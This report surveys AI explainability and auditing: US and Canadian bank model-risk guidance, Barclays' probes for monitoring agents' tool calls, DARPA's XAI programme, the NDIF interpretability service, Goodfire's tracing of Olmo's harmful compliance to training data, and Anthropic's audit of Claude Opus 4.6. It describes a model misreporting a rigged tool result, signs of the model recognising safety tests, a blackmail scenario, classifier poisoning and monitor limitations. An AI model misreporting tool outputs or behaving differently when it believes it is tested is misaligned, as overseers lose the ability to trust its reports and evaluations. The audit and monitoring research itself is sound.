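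The bank then has to find the cause. SR 11-7 directs it to consider whether the model leaves out an important factor or mishandles an interaction between factors, or whether the discrepancy was due to chance. To tell these apart, the validator needs to know how the model uses each factor. Back-testing also can't directly check the model's predictions for people the bank refused, since the bank never learns whether they would have repaid. For them, the validator has to rely more on whether the model's treatment of their applications makes sense.

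The validator can judge this by reading the points on a scorecard, but needs a method like SHAP for a model with hundreds of trees. Sensitivity analysis also helps, and the Federal Reserve and OCC recommend varying several inputs at once to expose unexpected interactions. At this bank, doing so would show that high debt raises the estimate more when there is also a late payment.

A validator inside the bank can also run the shuffled-label test on the explanation method, which an outside auditor without access to the model cannot do. The validator's findings may help the bank write the reasons it must give refused applicants, but giving those reasons is a separate legal duty.

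### The guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. It also replaces a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but relaxes much of the rest.

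| | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method based on theory | Only "complex" ones, not simple arithmetic or fixed rules with no such theory behind them |
| Frequency of review | At least yearly | Depends on the model and how often it changes |
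| Who validates | People with no stake in the result | The rigour of the review matters more than the bank's organisational structure |

The narrower definition leaves out simple spreadsheet calculations, although SR 11-7 had warned that spreadsheets were particularly prone to model risk. The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They base this statement on existing regulations, so it may change less than it seems to. They can still act against a bank if its poor management of model risk breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

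SR 26-2 is more explicit than SR 11-7 about explanation in one respect. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say that "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models may be a more practical way to assess the conceptual soundness of some models than evaluating the theory. This suits machine-learned models, which often have little theory to evaluate, but a bank could choose the comparison and never explain the model.

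A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The agencies excluded these models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Each bank should use its own risk management and governance practices to decide on suitable controls for these models. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, including the loan model above.

SR 11-7 arguably would not have covered a text-only chatbot either, because the chatbot's output is not a number. The Federal Reserve and OCC still wanted a "rigorous control process" for qualitative methods outside their definition of a model. The exclusion matters most when a bank uses a language model to produce a figure, such as a credit score.

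### Arguments about the exclusion

Supporters of the exclusion can point out that the old rules fit these systems badly. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) argues that SR 11-7 assumed a validated model would produce stable outputs until its next review, which is not true of an agent whose developer keeps retraining it. *Recursive Governance* (2026) adds that an agent can change without any event that would alert the bank. A bank can list a loan model's inputs and outputs in its inventory in advance, but some of these details may be determined for an agent only while it is running.

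*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) objects that the main US framework for supervising models does not cover the agents now entering consumer finance. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), banks must fall back on broader frameworks, which assess the institution and its processes but leave a gap in assessing the reliability of the agent itself.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) goes further and claims that the process of model-risk management transfers to agents "with high fidelity". For example, a bank would keep a register of agents instead of models and rank each agent by how autonomous it is, how reversible its actions are, and how much damage it could do.

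The critics have the better case. An agent that changes every month needs more frequent checks than a scorecard, and SR 26-2 already lets the timing of validation depend on how often a model changes. The supporters' arguments are therefore stronger against the yearly review in SR 11-7 than against including agents in SR 26-2, which replaced it. Some tests would still need redesigning, since there may be no later outcome, such as a default, to compare with an agent's answer.

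### Canada's Guideline E-23

Canada has moved in the opposite direction. In September 2025, its financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published a new version of its model-risk rules, *Guideline E-23* (2025). It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to banks, insurers and trust companies. The previous version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates. The new one covers any model that processes data "to generate results", including AI, as DWW points out in a note on the changes.

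When firms asked OSFI how its expectations for generative AI differed from those for traditional models, OSFI replied that its principles do not vary with the type of algorithm. A firm that uses ChatGPT to summarise documents still has to assess the risk of that use, but it can give it a low rating, and models with negligible risk can escape most of the requirements.

OSFI sets no minimum level of explainability in the guideline and, as its *Backgrounder* confirms, prohibits no modelling approach. When a firm plans to use AI, the model's owner should consider how much transparency and explainability the use requires, and whether it needs other controls, especially if the model is a "black box" or acts autonomously. A bank could therefore use a model it cannot explain if it limited what the model was allowed to do.

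Firms still have this duty when they buy a model from someone else. When firms asked what to do about suppliers unwilling to share enough documentation, OSFI made no allowance for such suppliers. It also refused a grace period for validating suppliers' updates after deployment, though firms may allow exceptions for limited uses.

### Monitoring agents at Barclays

Requirements like these give banks a reason to study the internals of language models. Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater, who work on risk analytics at Barclays in New York, have published several papers on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. Their *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) particularly emphasizes meeting regulators' demands for interpretability. They believed it was the first application of the field to finance, although *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) had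 already discussed uses in financial services. Tatsat and Shater were giving their own views, not necessarily the bank's.

Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). A single number in an activation usually helps to represent several unrelated concepts, so reading the numbers one by one reveals little. An SAE is a small network that turns the activation x into a longer list h, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

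$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b),\qquad x'=W_{\text{dec}}h$$

W<sub>enc</sub>, W<sub>dec</sub> and b are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-x'\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert h\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation x′. The second sums the entries of h, so the SAE does best if it uses only a few of them, and α sets the weight of this term. Each entry is called a feature. To label a feature, researchers typically give another language model the texts that activate it most strongly and ask what they have in common.

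In a 2025 experiment, Tatsat and Shater identified features that responded to biased statements about borrowers, then measured what share of all active features these made up in new loan text. The share was 41% for a sentence calling a single mother with irregular income high-risk, which they flagged, and 25% for one about income and debt ratios, which they passed. The published results include only five invented sentences, so this is more a demonstration than a test. The method detects biased wording but doesn't show that a lending decision depended on a borrower's sex.

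Their more recent work concerns agents. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, monitor the moment when an agent decides whether to use a tool, such as a market-data service or a program that sends email. The aim is to catch mistakes before the agent acts:

1. Stop at the point of decision and record the model's activations at several layers, averaged over the last 32 tokens.
2. Use SAEs to convert them into a list of features, z.
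3. Apply a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each feature a weight and converts the total into a probability. The first probe estimates whether the task needs a tool, using p = σ(w·z + b), where w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result between 0 and 1.
4. Apply a second probe, which rates the next action as low, medium or high risk.
5. Allow the action, block it, or send it to a person for review.

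They trained the probes on records of agents' decisions and tested them on two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. They also trained probes on the raw activations, without an SAE. The last row of the table is calculated from the counts for the SAE probes' test cases.

| Accuracy | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed: SAE features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
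| Tool needed: raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Risk level: SAE features | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Risk level: raw activations | 94.0% | 96.3% |
| Risk level: always answering "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% |

The risk probe's 90.3% is less impressive than it looks because nearly all the actions were low-risk. Of the 69 high-risk actions in the GPT-OSS test, it recognised 49 and rated 17 as low. The tool-need probe is more useful. When the researchers replayed tasks with GPT-OSS, the agent failed to call a tool at 34% of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of those failures. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) similarly reports that a simple probe can detect when a tool is needed, even when the agent does not call one.

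Tatsat and Shater accept the lower accuracy of SAE features because a reviewer can see which features triggered a warning. How much this helps depends on the features' labels. Several of the risk probe's top features concern passwords and logging in, which makes sense for risky actions. But the top features for tool need have labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "punctuation, numbers, list sequences", and an investigator would learn little from them about why an agent skipped a compliance check.

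The features may also explain the probe without explaining the agent. When the researchers set the ten most important features to zero, the probe changed its answer in four of ten GPT-OSS cases. Removing 200 features changed its answer in one in ten Gemma cases. The researchers acknowledge that this shows what the probe relies on, and that they have not tested whether the same features control the agent's decision.

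Without retraining, the risk probe did worse on a second set of tasks, agreeing with the expected rating less than half the time. In one share-trading task, it rated all five actions as high-risk, including looking up account details. A bank would have to recalibrate the probes for its own tools. It would also need access to the model's activations, which it can't get from a supplier that sells only the model's answers.

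In *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, Mannix (2026) calls the system a "research setup", so the article is not evidence of how Barclays controls agents in daily use. The two researchers also discussed the system that October in a podcast, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026). SR 26-2 does not require this kind of monitoring because it excludes agents. The work fits better with a bank's general need to investigate failures, and Tatsat and Shater justify it by the need for audit and root-cause analysis.

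### Cost, and the incentive to keep models simple

There is little public evidence on what validation costs. During OSFI's consultation, firms said that some institutions might have hundreds of models and that validating them all would be onerous. They also asked for three years to prepare, and OSFI gave them about a year and a half. OSFI published no cost figures with these complaints, and the firms had an interest in lighter rules.

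It is also unclear whether the rules have kept banks on simpler models, though they do create an incentive to use them. Under E-23, complexity and autonomy can raise a model's risk rating, and models with higher ratings get more frequent and intensive review. The Federal Reserve likewise says that inherent risk increases with complexity. A bank choosing between a scorecard and a slightly more accurate neural network would have to weigh the extra accuracy against years of additional validation. But the bank might prefer the scorecard anyway, because it is cheaper to run or makes decisions easier to explain to customers. To isolate the effect of the rules, researchers would need to compare similar lenders under different validation requirements. The $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2 might eventually allow such a comparison, though banks on either side of it also differ in other ways.

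## University grants: DARPA's Explainable AI programme and the National Deep Inference Fabric

The two Barclays researchers could study their agents' activations because OpenAI and Google had released the models' weights and the researchers had computers that could run them. Many university researchers and independent auditors lack such computers, so what they can study depends on who funds them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, paid for new explanation methods and for experiments to test whether those methods helped people. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is paying for shared access to the internals of large models.

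### What DARPA paid for

DARPA's Explainable AI programme, or XAI, ran from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, say it was meant to help end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Such a user might be an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's alerts to pursue, or an operator sending an autonomous vehicle on a mission.

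DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $17.4 million for the programme in the 2018 financial year and $18.8 million in 2019, and requests $26.1 million for 2020. That makes about $62 million for three of the programme's years. One team, led by the company Charles River Analytics and including two universities, had a four-year contract worth close to $8 million. None of this was grant money, because DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), ruled out grants and offered contracts and cooperative agreements.

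Eleven teams developed explanation methods. Some changed neural networks to learn features people could understand, and others built models that were readable from the start, as Rudin recommends. A third group treated the model as a black box and inferred a simpler model from its behaviour, as LIME does. The Charles River team searched a network for its representations of user-defined concepts, then added or removed each concept to measure its effect on the output.

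DARPA set two problem areas. In data analytics, a system picks out events of interest from large collections of images and other media and explains its choices to an analyst. In autonomy, a system such as a drone explains its actions to its operator. Three teams worked on both areas, five only on data analytics and three only on autonomy.

A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. According to the team, an explanation changes the user's mental model, or their idea of how the system works. A better mental model should help the user perform the task and judge when to trust the system. DARPA also wanted a computer model that could predict how well an explanation would work. This proved too ambitious, and the team produced descriptive accounts instead.

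The Naval Research Laboratory, as independent evaluator, drew up a framework for testing the explanations on people. It compared users who got full explanations, partial explanations or none, and users of a standard system that could not produce explanations. Gunning and Aha list the possible measures as satisfaction, mental model, task performance and trust. They list "correctability", which covers finding and correcting a system's errors, only as "extra credit", so scrutability was optional.

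### An experiment with 124 people

A team at Oregon State University wanted to know whether explanations could help people judge when to let an AI act for them. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, describe several of the team's experiments. In the first, 124 people watched an AI play a simple strategy game in which it controlled a tank and repeatedly chose one of four areas to attack. The researchers divided them into four groups:

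- One group saw no explanations.
- One saw saliency maps of what the AI was focusing on.
- One saw bars showing the different types of reward that the AI expected.
- One saw both the maps and the bars.

Each person worked through 14 decisions. They predicted what the AI would do, then saw its choice and any explanation. At the end of the two-hour session they described how they thought the AI worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

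Only the group that saw both types of explanation scored significantly higher than the group that saw none. The reward bars helped people predict the AI's choices more than the saliency maps did, but success varied widely between decisions in every group. There was no evidence that any group's predictions improved during the session. These results are discouraging for auditors, who often need to know what a model will do in untested situations.

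A later experiment had a better outcome. The researchers adapted the US Army's "after-action review", in which soldiers go over what was supposed to happen, what happened and why. Participants with experience of strategy games but no background in AI watched a new AI play a more complex game and tried to find flaws in its reasoning. Everyone saw the same explanations, but only some followed the review procedure, which required them to predict the AI's next action before seeing it.

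People who followed the procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found significantly more of the ten flaws the researchers were counting, and a larger proportion of their reports were correct. Because both groups had the same explanations, the improvement came from the way people used them. An audit team could easily copy the procedure, but it would not know how many flaws there were, so it could not tell when to stop looking.

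### Explanations that please users

Matt Turek took over the programme in 2019. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, his slides about its results, he counts about 12,700 participants in its user studies. Some 10,800 of them took part unsupervised, for example through an online marketplace for paid tasks, so few can have resembled professional auditors.

The studies found that people prefer AI systems that explain their decisions to systems that do not. That is useful to a company designing a product, but people may like unfaithful explanations. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a later experiment on matching conference papers with reviewers, in which explanations from popular methods made participants more confident. Confidence helps only if the decisions are good, and an auditor examining a faulty model needs explanations that reduce confidence.

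DARPA aimed for "appropriate" trust, which should fall when a system is unreliable. A team can measure this by checking whether people rely on the system less when it is wrong, but not by collecting satisfaction ratings. The experiments took place in what Bordt and colleagues would call a cooperative setting, unlike an audit of a bank that is defending its refusals.

Turek reports that explanations are most helpful when the AI is wrong and particularly valuable in unusual cases, but that the effort of interpreting them can make people perform worse. An auditor could therefore use ordinary tests to find suspicious or unusual cases, and use explanations only for those.

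Turek treats regulators as a separate type of user from a system's operators, who need help with the decision in front of them. Regulators need to know that patterns of decisions are defensible and comply with policy, so even a good explanation of why one drone turned left is of little use to them.

### Tools that auditors could use

One XAI tool, from Carnegie Mellon University, helps users check whether an image classifier has been "poisoned", which an auditor might well have to do. An attacker poisons a classifier by tampering with its training so that it gives wrong answers whenever a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, is present. Ordinary test images lack the trigger, so the classifier appears to work. The tool alters images until the classifier makes mistakes, and the altered images show the user roughly what the trigger might look like. The user then adds the suspected trigger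 to other images to see whether it causes errors there too.

According to Turek, as of September 2020, a person using this tool did better than automated detection systems did alone. The work also showed that an attacker does not need the exact trigger, so people other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned model.

Another project, by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, explained a classifier that detected collapsed lungs on medical images. It showed radiologists examples chosen to teach them why the classifier had reached its decision. The radiologists became better at predicting the classifier's answer than at identifying the condition. An auditor needs to predict a model's answers, including the wrong ones, though a hospital would not want its doctors to copy the classifier's mistakes.

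The programme also produced evidence on DARPA's initial assumption that explainable models have to be less accurate. A method from the University of California, Berkeley, compared the parts of an image behind a classifier's decision with the evidence the classifier had used in training, and corrected some decisions where the two differed. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. The gains were small but fit Rudin's experience with the electrical grid.

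When the programme ended, its teams put code, papers and reports into a public collection called the Explainable AI Toolkit, or XAITK. Auditors can use the software without DARPA's permission, but they still need enough access to the model they are auditing.

### Why universities study small models

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) examined 184 interpretability papers to see which open-weight models researchers were studying. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would earn about 25%. Much better open models were available by then.

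The size of those models is one likely reason. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than ten of the 80-gigabyte processors used in well-equipped laboratories can hold. Even a university with enough processors has to split the model across them and adapt its experiment to the split. Companies rent out access to large models over the internet, but normally only black-box access.

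NSF gave Northeastern University in Boston $9 million to set up the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). NSF said the project would offer US researchers a view of large models' internal computations that was "currently unavailable in academia". According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is now open and free for research, and runs in partnership with a computing centre at the University of Illinois. NDIF loads each model once, and many researchers share it.

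### Sending an experiment to a shared model

Researchers write experiments for NDIF with a free software package called NNsight. The process has five steps:

1. The researcher writes a short program that names a model, supplies some text and specifies which activations to read or change.
2. NNsight records these instructions without carrying them out, and turns them into an "intervention graph", a map of the calculations to add to the model's own.
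3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file.
4. NDIF runs the model on the supplied text and carries out the researcher's calculations at the specified points. If the model is spread over many processors, each one receives the whole graph and applies it to its own share of the weights.
5. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher asked to save.

In one example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues gave a small Llama model the words "The truth is the". They used three lines of code to set three neurons in one layer to 10 at the last word, and the model's prediction for the next word changed from "truth" to "lie". This is a stronger test than looking for neurons that are active when a model discusses lies, because it shows that changing these three neurons changes the output.

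The graph has a simple structure. Let V be the values in the model's own calculation and A the operations that produce them, and let V′ and A′ be the values and operations that the researcher adds. "Getters" carry values from the model to the added operations, and "setters" carry results back:

$$\mathcal{G}\subseteq V\times A',\qquad \mathcal{S}\subseteq V'\times A$$

The combined graph must not contain a loop. For example, a researcher can use an activation from layer 10 to change layer 20, but cannot use one from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same pass, because the model calculates layer 20 from layer 10.

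Researchers can store and share these graphs. An auditor who reported that a group of neurons made a model refuse fewer dangerous requests could publish the graph with the report. The developer or a second auditor could then repeat the experiment without rebuilding the whole set-up, if they had access to the same model.

### The models NDIF can offer

In April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* listed four models: Llama-3.1-405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J-6B, and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. Researchers can also ask NDIF to load other open models, including versions saved partway through training. The Barclays researchers used gpt-oss-20B, so a university without its own cluster could use NDIF to try to reproduce their probes.

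It is difficult to tell how much research the service has made possible. Hugging Face's page *National Deep Inference Fabric* lists recent papers by project members, including *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, but the members did not necessarily use the service for them.

NDIF's main limitation for auditors is that it covers only models with open weights, which rules out the leading commercial systems. Companies such as Anthropic study the internals of their own closed models, but outsiders cannot repeat those experiments without permission. A result from Llama may suggest what to look for in a closed model, but the auditor would still have to test that model.

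A developer could run a similar service on its own computers, so that auditors could experiment on a model without receiving its weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues present their design as a technical standard for such structured access. The developer would have to restrict what auditors could save, since an experiment that can read any internal value could also copy the weights piece by piece. Those restrictions might prevent some legitimate tests, and auditors would have to trust that the developer was running the right model.

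### Tracing behaviour to training data in Olmo

Researchers with access to a model's weights and activations can see how it responds to an input, but not which part of its training caused that response. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes much more about its Olmo language models, including training data, training recipes, intermediate versions and evaluation software. In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire, an interpretability company, had used this material to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples.

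Goodfire studied preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Training makes the model more likely to write responses like the preferred one. A dataset can have hundreds of thousands of these pairs, and nobody can predict their combined effect by reading them.

Preference training improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as a request for dangerous instructions framed as fiction. Goodfire traced part of this change to training pairs in which the preferred response encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. The researchers could then change the data, retrain the model and compare it with Ai2's official version. They wanted to restore the refusals without losing the other improvements.

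Goodfire's method, "predictive data debugging", also predicts which behaviours the data will strengthen before the full training begins. It uncovered one that nobody would have thought to test for. The training made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. This behaviour is harmless, but finding it is encouraging for auditors because the explanations that Adebayo and colleagues tested were poor at revealing unsuspected faults.

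| What outsiders can use | What they can find out |
|---|---|
| A commercial model's inputs and outputs | How it behaves in the cases they test |
| An open-weight model through NDIF | Which internal states affect its outputs |
| Olmo's data, recipes and intermediate versions as well | Which training examples contributed to a behaviour |

The last row still does not give a complete explanation. Goodfire accounted for only part of the increase in harmful answers, and knowing which training examples caused a behaviour does not reveal how the model now produces it. To show that the data caused the change, an auditor would also need the money to retrain the model and compare versions.

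### Grants for records and audit tools

Most developers will not publish as much as Ai2, so auditors of their systems depend on the records the developers keep. Two UK projects have addressed this record-keeping.

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder, awarded £1.1 million to the universities of Aberdeen, Oxford and Cambridge for the Realising Accountable Intelligent Systems (RAInS) project. The team set out to build prototypes that would let developers keep secure, tamper-proof records of a system's characteristics and behaviour, and share them with the authorities after an accident or complaint. The University of Aberdeen's *Universities receive £1.1m for AI accountability project* compares this aim to a flight recorder.

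A record like this could preserve what an investigator needs to rerun a decision such as the refused loan, though it would not explain the model. Tamper-proofing protects only what the developer chose to record, so someone still has to decide what the record must include.

The second project involves the people AI systems affect. The Data Lab's *£3.5 million participatory AI auditing project to empower sector stakeholders* (2024) describes a consortium led by the University of Glasgow. Its funding comes from Responsible AI UK, a research programme that gave £12 million to three such projects. The researchers plan to build a "workbench" of tools to help people with no background in AI take part in audits. They also plan training and a route towards certifying AI systems.

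They chose test cases in health, media, cultural heritage and writing. One involves predicting which patients will have to return to hospital, and another involves using AI to write Wikipedia articles in under-represented languages. A fluent speaker of such a language could spot a false or insulting sentence that a technical auditor would miss. In the Oregon State experiments, people who knew games but not AI found many flaws when they had a good procedure, which also gives some reason for optimism.

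### Who pays for this work in 2026

NSF spends over $700 million a year on AI, according to its page *Super Intelligence*, which is named after the US government's new term for AI. That covers everything from basic research to the use of AI in other sciences. NDIF's entire $9 million grant equals about 1.3% of one year's spending.

NSF also supports the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time, data and models. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* lists NDIF among the projects that use it. In September 2026, NSF made a five-year, $35 million agreement to continue the resource after its pilot, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026). Researchers apply for a share of the resources in monthly rounds. NAIRR does not pay for staff, so it helps teams that already have money for salaries but lack computers.

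The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a new DARPA-led programme on AI interpretability, control and robustness. The plan did not specify a budget for it, and it is unclear how much new funding has followed. Such a programme could fill a gap left by XAI if it named auditors among its intended users.

In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund offering grants of up to £1 million. It supports research on keeping AI systems safe and under control, of which interpretability is only one part. The fund combines government money with contributions from philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences and companies including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

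Companies also pay universities directly. In October 2026, the University of Virginia's School of Data Science announced in *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* that Mace AI would fund one doctoral student at the university to work on interpretability and safety. Mace AI tests other companies' AI agents by trying to manipulate them as a hacker would. The gift covers the 2026–27 academic year and can be renewed.

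There is no sign that Mace AI has tried to influence the research, and a company that looks for weaknesses in other firms' agents has good reason to want better methods. Still, a doctorate takes several years, so a student whose funding must be renewed after one year may hesitate to choose a subject the sponsor dislikes. A university can reduce this pressure by securing the money for the whole degree and keeping the right to publish without the sponsor's approval.

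The conflict is greater when a researcher examines the sponsor's own model. A researcher who publishes a damaging result might lose both the funding and the access needed for further work. Goodfire did not have this problem with Olmo, because anyone can download the material and check its findings. But it now also assesses OpenAI's closed models, which outsiders cannot download to check its findings.

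Publicly funded researchers are not fully independent, because the funder still chooses the subject. DARPA wanted explanations for analysts and operators, so the teams it funded spent four years working mainly on what those users needed. But DARPA was not selling the systems the teams explained, so it had less to lose from an unfavourable result than a developer paying for research on its own model.

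## Reading Claude Opus 4.6's internal states before release

The conflict of interest is most obvious when a developer audits its own model, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it in February 2026. Its researchers used white-box access to investigate odd behaviour found in testing. They published some of the results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, and more in a May paper on a new way to turn activations into readable text.

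### Features from a sparse autoencoder

One of the tools was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of network that the Barclays researchers used to break activations into labelled features. To label a feature, Anthropic's researchers looked at the texts that activated it most strongly and at the words it made the model more likely to produce. One feature in Opus 4.6 made the words "Russia" and "Moscow" more likely, so Anthropic took it to represent Russia.

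Anthropic trained its SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used it during training to monitor features related to deception, distress and being tested. The features related to being tested were active for genuine reasons in about one in 1,000 transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Some of these transcripts came from broken tasks, such as one with an empty database.

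An SAE can show only the concepts it has features for. Someone also has to work out what the active features mean together, which can be difficult when there are dozens.

### Turning an activation into text and back

Anthropic therefore also used a tool that describes activations in sentences. In February it called the tool an "activation oracle" and promised details later. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) provides those details under the tool's new name, natural-language autoencoder (NLA).

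An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation, h, and writes a description of it, z. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2$$

R(z) is the reconstructor's output, and 𝔼 means the average over many activations and descriptions.

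A plain copy of the model writes nonsense when used as a verbalizer, because it has never received one of its own middle-layer activations as an input. Anthropic deals with this through a "warm start". For each of many text snippets, Claude Opus 4.5 summarises the four or five things a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

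Reinforcement learning then repeats these steps:

1. Collect a batch of activations from the original model, which stays unchanged throughout.
2. Have the verbalizer describe them.
3. Have the reconstructor rebuild each activation from its description, and give the verbalizer a higher reward the smaller the error.
4. Adjust the verbalizer to make highly rewarded descriptions more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.
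5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce its errors.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the test set contained just (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance of each activation from that average is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.7, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.8), its squared errors are 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.15. The FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

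The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. But the reward depends only on whether a description helps the reconstructor, so false descriptions that help are rewarded as much as true ones.

### Why an early version answered in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to someone who wrote in English at 3 a.m. that they were in despair and drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room.

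NLA descriptions mentioned Russian at words earlier in the message than "vodka", which looks like the obvious cause of the Russian reply. The SAE's Russia feature also became active before "vodka". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They examined four more transcripts, in which the model had switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions referred to the eventual language long before the model used it, and hardly ever to other foreign languages.

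This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" native language from faint clues. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Retraining the model without them, as Goodfire did with parts of Olmo's data, would be stronger evidence. This is still the audit's most convincing finding, because the descriptions led to a specific prediction that the researchers could check without an NLA.

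### A tool result that the model misreported

In another test, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 as though the tool had produced it. Some of the active SAE features were related to deception, so the researchers investigated whether the model meant to mislead the user.

NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and later copied that answer instead of the tool's. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, a map of how features influence one another and the output. The graph showed that a feature for "ends in 91", which had been active since the question, outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool's result.

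The descriptions mentioned deception only after the model had given the wrong report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An auditor who had looked only at the deception features would have reached a more alarming conclusion.

### Signs that the model recognised tests

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than in real use. Auditors can look for signs of this recognition in what the model writes, but the model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

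To check whether the model recognized tests without saying so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of its responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. Another language model then judged whether any of the 50 descriptions referred to being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with that model's judgments 97% of the time.

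Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the method flagged 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. It also flagged 16% of runs in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions, such as deleting important files, though the model never mentioned being tested in any of them. It flagged under 1% of real conversations whose users had allowed training on their data.

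Nobody can look up what a model "believes", so the researchers checked whether the readings moved as expected when they changed the situation:

- **Tests and real use:** The readings flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. They flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding tool, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.
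- **Steering:** The researchers subtracted the model's activations for a prompt about an ordinary conversation from those for a prompt about being tested. Adding the difference to the model's activations raised the readings on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered them.
- **Realism:** They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more natural. A chemistry exam question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The readings fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

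These checks give more reason to trust comparisons between evaluations than the percentages themselves. A transcript counts if even one of its 50 descriptions is flagged, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% per description would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss cases. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the method flagged fewer transcripts than were identified from the model's own written remarks, apparently because it sampled only 50 tokens from a very long response.

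The verbalizer may also add its own inferences, because it is a capable language model. If an activation represented only a bug in a well-known program, the verbalizer's description might include a guess that the task came from a benchmark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think a verbalizer has less scope for such guesses than a model that can reread the whole conversation.

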